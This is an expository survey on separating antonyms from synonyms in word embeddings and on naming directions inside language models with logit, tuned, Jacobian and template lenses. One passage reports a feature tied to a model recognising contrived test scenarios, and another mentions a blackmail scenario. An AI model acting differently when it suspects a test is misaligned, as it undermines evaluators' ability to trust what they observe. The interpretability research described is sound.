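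When antonyms appear in the same sentence, this mostly adds to the overlap between their contexts. Take "she ran hot and cold water into the bath", with a window of five words on each side. *Hot* and *cold* share the contexts *she*, *ran*, *and*, *water*, *into* and *the*. If the program first deletes the very common words, they share *ran*, *water* and *bath*, which is now close enough to fall within both windows. Their contexts differ slightly because *hot* has *cold* as a context and *cold* has *hot*, but this affects only two columns among many thousands. In Karkada and colleagues' single-vector version, the sentence even pulls *hot* and *cold* directly towards each other.

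### How much the scores overlap

*Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) compares opposites, synonyms and random pairs using Dekang Lin's older measure of distributional similarity. Opposites averaged 0.064 (standard deviation 0.071) and synonyms 0.056 (standard deviation 0.057), both higher than random pairs. The gap between opposites and synonyms is only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

Synonyms tend to have slightly higher cosine similarity than antonyms in word2vec. In *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym–Synonym Distinction*, Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) trained skip-gram on about 14.5 billion words of web text and computed cosines for 2,100 word pairs, half synonyms and half antonyms. They measured the overlap by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random synonym pair has a higher cosine than a random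 antonym pair. The AUC was 0.64 for adjectives, 0.66 for nouns and 0.65 for verbs, where guessing would give 0.5. Given one pair of each kind, choosing the pair with the higher cosine as the synonyms would therefore be wrong about one time in three.

Newer embeddings have the same problem. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, plotted the cosines of synonym and antonym pairs in several models, from the word2vec era to OpenAI's text embeddings. In each model, the two distributions looked similar. Raising the similarity cutoff therefore removes unrelated words from a list of neighbours, but few antonyms.

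### Choosing which contexts to count

In experiments with a sorting task, Charles and Miller (1989) found that people could easily tell direct antonyms apart by their contexts. In 1991 they blanked out the adjectives in a set of sentences and asked people which word belonged where. People often confused synonyms but rarely confused antonyms. This surprised Charles and Miller, who had expected pairs like *strong* and *weak* to be interchangeable in most contexts. A whole sentence evidently tends to show which end of the scale a word is on, even if most of the individual words in it don't.

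Scheible and colleagues tried to find out which context words help tell antonyms from synonyms. They expected nouns to be poor clues, because a man can be happy, sad or unhappy. They expected verbs to be better clues, because an unhappy man and a sad man both cry and moan, while a happy man laughs and sings.

They tested this on 97 synonym pairs and 97 antonym pairs of German adjectives, using a parsed web collection of about 880 million words. For each adjective, they built one vector from the nouns within five words of it, and others from the verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The entries were PMI-like scores multiplied by the observed count, which gives rare co-occurrences less influence. A decision tree then learned a cosine cutoff. With verbs as contexts, it labelled pairs below 0.119 as antonyms and the rest as synonyms, and was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

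A second version used the difference between the two candidates' cosines with the same adjective. For *süß* (sweet), the cosine was 0.94 with *niedlich* (cute) and 0.18 with *sauer* (sour), so the tree received +0.76 for the first pair and −0.76 for the second. Scheible and colleagues also limited the contexts to those where the adjectives modified a noun that both occur with, to filter out unrelated senses. Verbs then reached 70.6% and nouns only 53.6%.

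These results show that antonyms are not distributionally identical to synonyms, and that nouns obscure much of the difference. But the second version is easier than reading a neighbour list, because it starts with one synonym and one antonym and only requires working out which is which. Scheible and colleagues also report the best result from several window sizes and classifiers, so with only 194 pairs the accuracy may be somewhat inflated.

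A simpler method uses two phrases that tend to contain antonyms, "from X to Y" and "either X or Y". In 2003 Dekang Lin and colleagues removed a neighbour if it appeared with the target word significantly often in these phrases. On 80 synonym pairs and 80 antonym pairs, this gave an F1 score of 90.5%. F1 combines precision, the share of the method's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. However, Lin's pairs were common words, and Scheible and colleagues point out that rarer antonyms may rarely occur in these phrases.

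### Training on words for the same thing

Adel and Schütze (2014), in *Using Mined Coreference Chains as a Resource for a Semantic Task*, changed the training text instead. A coreference chain is a list of the expressions in a document that refer to the same thing, so a chain can contain both *cows* and *cattle*, but not both *cows* and *milk*. They extracted 3.1 million chains from news text with an automatic tool and trained skip-gram on them, treating each chain as a sentence.

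In vectors from the ordinary text, the five nearest words to *woman* were *man*, *girl*, *believer*, *pharisee* and *guy*. In the chain vectors, they were *girl*, *prostitute*, *lupita*, *betsy* and *lehia*. *Man* dropped out because a text rarely calls the same person both a man and a woman, but several of the replacements are just names.

Adel and Schütze then trained a classifier to pick out antonyms from a word's 500 nearest neighbours, which is close to the problem a reader of a neighbour list faces. Its inputs were the cosines and neighbour ranks in each set of vectors. Adding the chain vectors raised F1 for nouns from 0.60 to 0.69, mainly because the classifier found 61% of the antonyms instead of 51%. Across all parts of speech, F1 rose only from 0.63 to 0.66. The chain vectors alone did worse than the ordinary ones, probably because they were trained on much less text.

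The method helps little with adjectives because a single thing can have opposite properties. Adel and Schütze found chains containing "a series of black and white shots" and "bright sides, but also difficult and dark ones". This is a serious limitation because many familiar antonyms are adjectives.

### Adding a dictionary

Nguyen and colleagues gave the training objective the comparison it lacks. For every word w and context c, they added

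(average cosine of w with its synonyms that occur with c) − (average cosine of w with its antonyms that occur with c)

Training maximises this quantity along with the usual skip-gram terms. For *hot* and *tap*, the second average includes *cold*, because *cold* is an antonym of *hot* and occurs with *tap*. Training therefore lowers the cosine between *hot* and *cold*. WordNet and the online dictionary Wordnik together supplied 363,309 pairs of synonyms and 38,423 pairs of antonyms.

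The table gives the AUC for separating synonyms from antonyms by cosine similarity. The middle column shows results for an earlier model that applies WordNet's pairs to each word as a whole instead of to each of its contexts.

| Word class | Skip-gram | Earlier WordNet model | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nouns | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Verbs | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

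The correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999 also rose, from 0.38 for skip-gram to 0.59. Nguyen and colleagues don't mention removing the test pairs from their dictionary lists, so part of the improvement may come from pairs that were already labelled in the training data.

Vectors can also be corrected after training. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) pulls known synonyms together and pushes known antonyms apart, while preserving the original distances between words as far as possible so that a word's neighbours move with it. Its lists contained 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The antonym pairs could cover at most 25,604 words, so at least 66% of the vocabulary had no listed antonym, and the procedure can separate those words from their antonyms only indirectly.

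The paper's starting scores show how much outside knowledge helps. Ordinary GloVe vectors had a correlation of 0.41 with the SimLex ratings, while Paragram vectors, which already incorporated lists of related words, had 0.69.

Counter-fitting moves each listed pair without checking where other words are. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes a successor, Attract-Repel, which pulls two synonyms together only if another word in the current batch is too close to one of them, compared with how close the synonyms are to each other.

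### Classifying pairs

Dictionaries are a poor basis for correcting Turkish vectors, because Turkish builds a huge number of word forms from each stem and dictionaries list few of them. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, therefore left the vectors unchanged and trained a language model to read both terms in a pair together and label them as synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms.

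It learned from 843,000 labelled pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, labelled about 827,000 of them for $65, and the rest came from a synonym dictionary. The results on the validation set were:

| Measure | Synonyms | Antonyms | Co-hyponyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The plain average of the three F1 scores (macro-F1) is 0.90. The classifier is weakest on synonyms, since about a quarter of the pairs it labelled as synonyms were something else. Tosun and colleagues attribute this to co-hyponyms, which they consider harder to separate from synonyms than antonyms are. The scores also largely measure agreement with Gemini, which supplied nearly all the labels. The researchers used the same validation set to choose the final version of the model and to compute these scores.

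Tosun and colleagues applied the classifier to about 1.3 billion pairs with a cosine above 0.70. They kept a pair only if the classifier labelled it synonymous with a confidence above 0.70 and did not label it antonymous when the terms were swapped. About 520 million pairs remained. A chain of plausible synonym links can still connect terms with very different meanings, as in a Turkish example that runs from *hot* through *spicy* and *pain* to *depression*. They therefore let a term join a cluster only if it was a synonym of more than 51% of the members.

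Classifiers like this can look better than they are if the same words appear in both the training and test pairs, because they may learn which words tend to have antonyms instead of learning the relation. Luisto collected published F1 scores on a standard English dataset under both conditions. Here are those for ICE-NET, a 2024 classifier, with two kinds of input vectors:

| Input vectors | Words may recur in the test | No word recurs in the test |
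|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.902 | 0.789 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.937 | 0.886 |

The score falls by 0.11 with fastText vectors, which come from text alone, and by 0.05 with vectors that already contain dictionary information.

The methods so far need different amounts of outside knowledge. Lin's phrases and Scheible and colleagues' verb contexts come closest to using text alone, although someone had to choose the phrases, and the cosine cutoff came from labelled pairs. The coreference method needs a tool that works out what each expression refers to and a dictionary for training the classifier. The remaining methods start from large lists of labelled pairs. Text therefore contains evidence about opposition, but standard word2vec training mixes it with every other difference in context. A dictionary or a labelled example is usually needed to show that the difference between *burn* and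 *shiver* matters more than the difference between *weather* and *chocolate*.

### Whether language models escape the problem

Distinguishing antonyms helps a language model in a way that it doesn't help word2vec, because a language model predicts the next token from all the preceding text, in order. After "he burned his tongue because the soup was too", a model predicts better if it gives *hot* a higher probability than *cold*. This resembles the fill-in-the-blank test that people pass easily.

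The cosines between a language model's vectors reflect meaning only loosely. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) took sentences containing a chosen word, replaced an earlier word with a synonym or an antonym, and measured how far the chosen word's last-layer vector turned. In LLaMA3 it turned by an average of 15 degrees for a synonym and 23 degrees for an antonym (cosines of about 0.96 and 0.92). Paraphrasing the sentence turned it by 39 degrees, even though a paraphrase keeps the meaning. A paraphrase changes more words than a single swap, so the angle seems to depend heavily on how much of the wording changes.

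*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) looked for the relations using cosines and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The study took 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into three short prompts, such as "The word A relates to B". For every layer, it averaged the activations over all the prompt's tokens and trained a probe to classify the relation. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs. The table shows the accuracy at the best layer for each relation. Guessing among the five options would give 0.20.

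| Relation of B to A | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponym (more specific) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernym (more general) | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonym | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

In all three models, the probe recognises antonyms most easily and synonyms least easily. Yet Diera and Scherp could barely tell the two apart by cosine similarity. In GPT-2 and Llama, average similarity was nearly the same for every relation, apart from a slight difference in Llama's final layer. Pythia, the smallest model, had a modest difference in its token embeddings that disappeared in later layers.

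Both results can be true because a probe can give a large weight to a small component of the activation. Suppose the averaged activation is (10, 1) for a prompt containing *hot* and *cold*, and (10, −1) for one containing *hot* and *scalding*. Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, because the first number dominates. A probe that uses only the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. Diera and Scherp also standardised each number before training their probes, which removes any part that all the examples share.

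The probe and the cosine also had different inputs. The probe's input was an average over a prompt containing both words, so the model could infer their relation from the prompt. For the cosines, Diera and Scherp left out the prompts and compared the vectors of the words themselves. They conclude that only directed probing can recover the distinction, but the comparison doesn't quite establish this, because it changes both the input and the method. The 0.98 also doesn't show that the vector for *hot* on its own is well separated from the vector for *cold*.

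Spelling may explain part of the high score for antonyms. Diera and Scherp's filters removed capitals and hyphens but would let through pairs like *happy* and *unhappy*, which a probe could identify as antonyms by the prefix. Keeping the training and test words separate doesn't prevent this, since the same prefixes occur in both.

The probe's results also depend on how the word pair is presented. Llama's accuracy, averaged over layers and relations, fell by 25 percentage points with the unfamiliar prompt "A occurs with B" and by 17 with just the two words. In a separate test, reversing the order of the words lowered the best accuracy on hyponyms from 0.89 to 0.65.

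Diera and Scherp then tested whether particular features drive the probe's answers. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In Llama, they selected the 256 of 32,768 features that a probe weighted most heavily for each relation. Adding the antonym features to unrelated pairs raised the share classified as antonyms by 79 percentage points. Removing those features turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 62% of the antonym pairs. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect. The effects in the two smaller models were weak or unstable.

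These causal results apply only to the probe. Diera and Scherp chose features because the probe relied on them, then measured the change in the probe's output. They didn't test whether removing the features makes Llama itself confuse *hot* with *cold* when it writes, and they don't claim that it would.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) also reports that language models do poorly on synonyms with different dictionary forms and better on hypernyms and hyponyms. It treats this as evidence against the distributional hypothesis. The finding counts against the idea that similarity of meaning is proportional to similarity of contexts, but Harris claimed only that the two correlate.

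### Checking a neighbour for opposition

To find out whether a neighbour is an antonym of the word you looked up:

1. Settle which sense you mean. Scheible and colleagues note that the opposite of *hot* is *cold* for temperature but *unattractive* for a person.
2. Look for a negative prefix or suffix, as in *unsafe* or *harmless*, then check a dictionary. Include the synonyms of each listed antonym. Nguyen and colleagues found only two antonyms of *good* in WordNet, *bad* and *evil*, but the synonyms of those two supply many more.
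3. Search the training text for both words in "from X to Y" and "either X or Y". Several hits suggest a contrast, though "either tea or coffee" shows that it need not be an opposition. A lack of hits means little if either word is rare.
4. List the verbs that occur near each word, preferably in sentences about the same nouns. If one word goes with *cry* and *moan* and the other with *laugh* and *sing*, they probably lie at opposite ends of a scale.
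5. Take about 20 sentences that contain either word, blank it out, and ask someone who hasn't seen them to choose between the two. If the person is nearly always right, the words are unlikely to be synonyms. They could still be co-hyponyms such as *cat* and *dog*, so ask as well whether the two words name opposite ends of one scale.
6. For a long list, use a classifier that reads both words together, and test it on pairs whose words never occur in its training data. Check a sample of its synonym labels by hand, since these are often the least reliable.

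If you have only the vectors, known antonyms can help you find a polarity axis. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) groups a model's whole-word tokens into 40 clusters, subtracts one vector from the other for each antonym pair within a cluster, and finds the main direction of these differences. You could then check whether your two words lie towards opposite ends of the axis for their own cluster. A single axis for the whole vocabulary is unlikely to work, because *hot* and *cold* differ in temperature while *rich* and *poor* differ in wealth. You could test each cluster's axis on a few antonym pairs that you didn't use to build it. If it gets those wrong, the neighbour's polarity remains uncertain.

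## Naming a direction in a language model by its nearest words

A researcher who wants to name a direction inside a language model needs a rule for deciding which words are near it. Several rules exist, and they measure different things. The researcher can't look up the direction in a dictionary, as they often can to check whether a word's neighbour is an antonym.

The rules apply in much the same way to a single activation, a sparse autoencoder feature or a concept vector. Researchers make a concept vector by subtracting average activations from the activations on prompts about one topic.

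### Four rules for finding the nearest tokens

We call the vector h. Each token w has an input vector e_w, which the model looks up when w occurs in the text, and an output vector u_w, which is its row in the unembedding matrix. "Norm" is the model's final normalisation, which divides a vector by its overall size and multiplies each number by a learned constant.

| Method | Score of token w | What makes a token near |
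|---|---|---|
| EmbedLens | cos(h, e_w) | Its input vector points the same way as h |
| Logit lens | u_w · norm(h) | The model would favour it next if the remaining layers changed nothing |
| Tuned lens | u_w · norm(Ah + b) | A trained map from h predicts it as the next output |
| Jacobian lens | u_w · norm(Jh) | Vectors like h tend to make it more likely, now or later in the text |

A, b and J are different for each layer, and they can change which word scores highest. As an invented example, let h be (3, 1), and let the output vectors be (1, 0) for *has* and (0, 2) for *spider*. If we ignore the normalisation, the logit lens gives *has* a score of 3 and *spider* a score of 2. Suppose the remaining layers, on average, swap the two numbers in h. Then Jh is (1, 3), and the Jacobian lens gives *has* a score of 1 and *spider* a score of 6.

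In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) built EmbedLens for models that accept images. Such a model cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a visual token, which enters the language model alongside the text. The researchers wanted to know what a visual token contains before the language model processes it. They argue that the unembedding matrix can't show this because it doesn't distinguish between information from the image and information the language model added. Using labelled photographs, they checked whether an object's name was among the five nearest input tokens of any visual token. The name appeared more often with EmbedLens than with the logit lens in the shallow and middle layers of several models. The test is easy to pass, because one photograph can produce hundreds of visual tokens, and a match among the five nearest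 input tokens of any one of them counts.

EmbedLens also returns tokens for vectors that carry no content. One group of visual tokens has almost the same average vector for every image, and its nearest input token is the fragment *igh*. A second group is nearest to *jav*. When Fan and colleagues deleted both groups, the model's average benchmark score went from 52.7 to 52.8. They used the fragments only as labels to track the groups through the layers. A reader could easily have mistaken the nearest token for a group's meaning if it had been a word like *night*.

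The logit lens is an older method, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist published in 2020. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies it to a 34-layer Gemma model given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers of the article's chart, the top tokens are ordinary continuations such as *been*, *not* and *a*. *Spider* and *legs* appear only after layer 26, and *eight* at layer 29. The method assumes that every layer encodes information in the same way as the final layer, which is less plausible the earlier the layer.

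Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for this. It uses a matrix A and a constant vector b, trained for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output. This makes it good at predicting the next token but often poor at naming what a layer holds. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares the lenses on a prompt that the model can complete with *red* only by first inferring that it concerns Mars. The tuned lens ranked *red* first from 38% of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens gave *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. In the early layers, A hardly changes the vector, and the tuned lens's advantage in prediction comes from b. Since b is the same for every activation, that part of the readout contains no information about h.

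### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic and published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. Its starting point is a question about cause and effect. If you change one number in an activation slightly, how much does each number in the final layer change? The table of all these rates of change is called the Jacobian matrix. It differs from text to text, because the layers in between are not linear, so the method takes an average:

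J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the activation, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average runs over all such pairs (t, t′) in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. This gives one matrix per layer.

Averaging across texts is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one text. An activation that represents spiders might raise the score of *eight* in a question about legs. It wouldn't in a story about a spider in the bath, but it might make *spider* more likely in both texts.

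To read an activation h, you multiply it by J, apply the normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and sort the tokens by score. The normalisation divides every token's score by the same amount, so the order depends on the dot product of h with a fixed vector for each token, called the token's J-lens vector. In the example above, the J-lens vector of *spider* is (2, 0), and its dot product with (3, 1) gives the score of 6. As in word2vec, sorting by dot product favours tokens with long vectors.

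On the Gemma prompt, *J-Space* found *spiders* in the J-lens readout from layer 21, and as the top word from layer 22 to 24, several layers before *spider* appeared in the logit lens readout. Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens and the other two lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known but unspoken intermediate word, and the J-lens recovered that word more reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and much larger on other kinds of prompt, such as planning a rhyme. Ten prompts were enough to build a J-lens that beat both other lenses. However, *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at nearly every layer of two much smaller models. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the insides of models, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models.

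Just after the point where J-lens readouts start to make sense, the J-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token reach an average cosine similarity of about 0.7, but the two lenses usually give different top tokens.

### From a ranked list to a few components

A ranked list often contains several words for one idea, such as *spider*, *spiders* and a translation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also use sparse decomposition, which approximates h as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, each multiplied by a positive number.

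Suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0) for *spider*, (0.96, 0.28) for *spiders* and (0, 1) for *legs*, and h is (2, 1). The dot products with h are 2.20 for *spiders*, 2.00 for *spider* and 1.00 for *legs*, so a ranked list gives two forms of the same word before *legs*. A simple decomposition instead subtracts the best match from h and scores the words again on the remainder. Subtracting 2.20 × *spiders* leaves (−0.11, 0.38). *Spider* now scores −0.11 and *legs* scores 0.38, so the second component is *legs*.

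Gurnee and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure, gradient pursuit, and usually allow at most 25 tokens. In the middle layers, after about 25 tokens, adding another J-lens vector typically improves the fit no more than adding a random direction would.

An activation can have more than one decomposition. In the example, 2 × *spider* + 1 × *legs* equals (2, 1), but so does 2.08 × *spiders* + 0.42 × *legs*. Ties like this are unavoidable when the vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues decomposed activations from a sum with an intermediate result of 21, the selected tokens included near misses such as *26* and *29*. A decomposition is only one of several short descriptions of a direction, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact choice of word.

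### Why the first third of the layers reads as noise

In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the top J-lens tokens usually make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues leave two explanations open. Early activations may not yet contain anything the model could output as words, or they may contain it in a form that the averaged Jacobian doesn't capture.

One of their experiments provides evidence about this without using the J-lens for measurement. They replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model onward, the same change in mixture left the activation near one country until it switched abruptly to the other. J-lens readouts start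 to make sense at about the same depth, so the boundary is probably a real feature of the model, though earlier layers may still hold content that words could name.

At least some of the noise in the J-lens's words for early layers must come from the lens itself. In *R-Lens Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) got clearer words from the same early-layer activations by changing only how the program computes the rates of change. The R-lens treats certain scaling and gating factors as constants during this calculation, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses.

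### What the averaged Jacobian estimates

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, set out in August 2026 to explain mathematically why an average of local slopes should give a sensible readout at all. Let y be the average of the model's final-layer vectors from the current position onwards, and treat it as a function f of the activation h. Ordinary least-squares regression gives the best linear prediction of y from h, with the slope

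W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The J-lens never runs this regression, but under one condition it arrives at the same matrix. Take the case where h is a single number with probability density p. Integration by parts gives

E[f′(h)] = −E[f(h) × (log p)′(h)]

If h follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then (log p)′(h) = −(h − μ)/σ². Substituting this gives

E[f′(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) / σ²

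The left side is the average slope and the right side is the regression slope. The same argument works for whole vectors, where the average Jacobian equals W*.

For example, let f(h) = h³, which has slope 3h². If h is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the regression slope are both 3. If h is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 and the regression slope is 0.6.

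When activations are close to normally distributed, the J-lens tokens are roughly the words that the best linear forecast of the model's future states points towards. The further the distribution is from normal, the more the tokens can differ from those words. A linear map also can't reproduce the curvature of the remaining layers. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrank towards the final layer, which fits the noise in early readouts. Their argument treats future states as a function of one activation, but those states also depend on the rest of the text.

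Yan and colleagues also measured how far ahead "now or later" extends, using the squared size of the Jacobian from one position to the other in each pair. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or its close neighbours, and others involved a few positions that affect, or are affected by, many others. The J-lens therefore mostly reflects what the model is about to say, along with the effects of a few unusually influential positions. Averaging over only the 10–20% of positions with the largest effects made the lens better at recovering intermediate concepts.

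### Shared contexts and promoted outputs

In word2vec, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* are neighbours because they occur around the same words. Under the logit lens or the J-lens, a token is near a direction because the direction raises that token's score, and the calculation does not compare the contexts of two words.

The closest equivalent in word2vec is the list that Torabi Asr and colleagues drew from the context vectors, which gave *fireplace* and *kitchen* for *house*. Both methods compare an internal vector with one vector for each possible output. EmbedLens is more like the ordinary list of word2vec neighbours because it takes cosines with the words' input vectors.

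The text that activates a direction can differ from the words the direction promotes. One sparse autoencoder feature that Gurnee and colleagues describe is most active on technical prose, including passages about bismuth, the Hubble constant and a conference in Tallinn. These passages suggest the label "technical writing", but the feature's J-lens tokens include *fake*, *fraud* and *suspicious*, and it is also active on hoax and April Fools' papers. When the researchers suppressed the feature while the model worked through a contrived test scenario, the number of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50, which supports a label based on the J-lens tokens.

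A single feature can need two names if it reads one direction from the activation and writes a different one back. Gurnee and colleagues examined features of this kind. For one of them, the J-lens tokens of the reading direction included *water*, *água* and *eau*, along with common French words such as *avec*. The tokens of the writing direction included *eau* and fragments beginning with *ea*. The feature apparently responds to the idea of water in a French text and promotes the start of the French word.

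Distributional similarity still affects a lens list, because the output vectors themselves come from training on text. Write z for norm(Jh). The difference between the scores of *hot* and *cold* is

u_hot · z − u_cold · z = (u_hot − u_cold) · z

If the two output vectors are nearly the same, this difference is small for any z of ordinary length, and a direction that promotes one word will also promote the other. Training tends to give similar output vectors to tokens that fit the same contexts, which probably helps explain why so many plurals and spelling variants appear at the top of lens lists.

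Antonyms might appear in the list for the same reason, although next-token prediction rewards a model for keeping them apart. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, a user reports that their pain has gone after taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one. At the same word in both messages, the J-lens tokens include *safely* and *safe* for the first dose, and *unsafe* and *dangerous* for the second. We therefore can't assume that a lens list mixes opposites as word2vec does, though one pair of prompts doesn't show that a lens always separates them.

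Lens lists do contain topically related words. After the model had read only *shark* at the start of a list of words, the J-lens readout contained *whale*, *fish*, *swimming*, *submarine* and *ocean*. A word2vec list could easily contain the same mixture, but for different reasons. In the lens readout, *whale* is a likely next item in a list that starts with *shark*, and *ocean* could well come up later. After eight animals, animal words dominated the readout whether or not they had occurred in the list. When *whale* appears in a readout like that, it stands for the category of animals, so "whale" would be too narrow a label for the direction.

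The table sets out which lessons from word2vec apply to lens lists.

| Lesson from word2vec | Does it apply to a lens list? |
|---|---|
| The list fills up even when nothing is close | Yes |
| Variants of one word take up several places | Yes, though sparse decomposition reduces this |
| Sorting by dot product favours long vectors | Yes, for the logit lens and the J-lens |
| The top words indicate the subject | Sometimes, but many features have unrelated top tokens |
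| Antonyms appear beside synonyms | Needs testing on the model and direction in question |
| Near words have similar contexts | No, because the lens measures an effect on output |

A direction's nearest words are a weaker guide to its subject because many directions promote no particular word. Gurnee and colleagues measured how far a feature's top token scores stand out from the rest, using excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve. A feature for numerical limits scored 20.9, and its top tokens included *limits*, *Limit* and *lím*. A feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation scored 0.5, and its top tokens had nothing to do with citations. Excluding features that produce the next token, at most about 15% of the features in any layer passed the researchers' threshold, so it makes sense to check the spread of the scores before reading the words.

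### Names from other directions or from word2vec

A direction's neighbours can also be other directions. The usual measure for two sparse autoencoder features is the cosine between their writing directions, so two features are "near" if adding either one would change the activation in almost the same way. This may help with something like the page-range feature, for which the vocabulary has no good word. But it only works if someone has already labelled the neighbours, and a wrong label will spread to the new feature. Two features with similar writing directions can also activate on different texts.

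A separate word2vec model can't name a direction by itself, because its dimensions don't correspond to those of an activation and a cosine between the two would be meaningless. You would first have to get tokens from a lens, then look them up in word2vec. This could help to group a long list of tokens by subject, or to find features with labels on the same topic. It would be a poor check of whether two researchers' labels agree, because "safe" and "unsafe" would get a high similarity score. Using word2vec would also bring back similarity of context, which the J-lens had left out of the comparison.

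### How much of a concept the words cover

The nearest words may account for very little of a direction. Gurnee and colleagues measured this with concept vectors. For each concept, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a lens component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder.

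The lens component held a median of 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 (roughly 75 degrees) between the component and the whole vector. By cosine alone, the 16 words would seem only loosely related to the concept.

The researchers then tested which part affects the model's answer. They prompted the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If the model was about to answer *soccer*, they removed the activation's component along the vector for *soccer* and added an equal amount along the vector for another sport, such as *rugby*. They repeated this across 14 categories with three kinds of vector, scaling every change to the same size.

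| Vector used for the swap | Trials with the new item in the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vector of the word | 88% |
| Lens component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The 5% fell to zero when the researchers also held the activation's lens coordinates at their original values in every layer. The remainder had evidently worked only by causing later layers to reintroduce the word.

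The lens component should have some advantage in this test, because J-lens vectors are built from effects on output and the test measures output. A second experiment is less circular, because the swapped concept is not the answer. Gurnee and colleagues took 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, such as working out that a clue refers to China before answering a question about that country. They built a vector for each middle step from other prompts and split it in the same way. The lens component typically held 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer to the one implied by the new concept in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, or 6% when the lens coordinates were held fixed.

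A label from the lens can still be wrong about other ways a model uses a concept. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the *Spanish* direction for the *French* one after a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The direction labelled *Spanish* therefore affects what the model reports about the language, but doesn't control which language it writes in. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* similarly warns against equating the space the J-lens vectors describe with the one the model works in.

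### Concepts that need more than one token

The J-lens has a vector for each token and none for anything longer. Claude's tokenizer splits *blackmail*, so in a scenario about blackmail the readout contains *black*, and the reader has to guess the rest. The same token could begin *black hole* or *black coffee*. Averaging the vectors of a phrase's tokens doesn't solve this, because *black hole* and *hole black* would get the same vector.

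Gurnee and colleagues' extension, the template lens, starts from a list of about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would come. The word's vector is the average activation at the end of these passages, minus the average for other words and adjusted for correlations between dimensions. This lens does find *blackmail*, but it can only find words on its list. A few of those words kept appearing near the top for unrelated texts, much like hubs in word2vec, so the researchers removed them by hand.

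Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, introduced a method in August 2026 that needs no fixed list. Their Concept Lens has two steps:

1. It takes tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible first tokens. The model receives the original prompt with each of them and completes the phrase, so *black* may become *black hole*.
2. It places each candidate in a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. It records the activations on the sentence about France and subtracts what those positions normally contain. Only the candidate varies, so what remains should mostly reflect the candidate. The method compares this vector with the original activation, after passing both through the lens, and ranks phrases and single tokens together.

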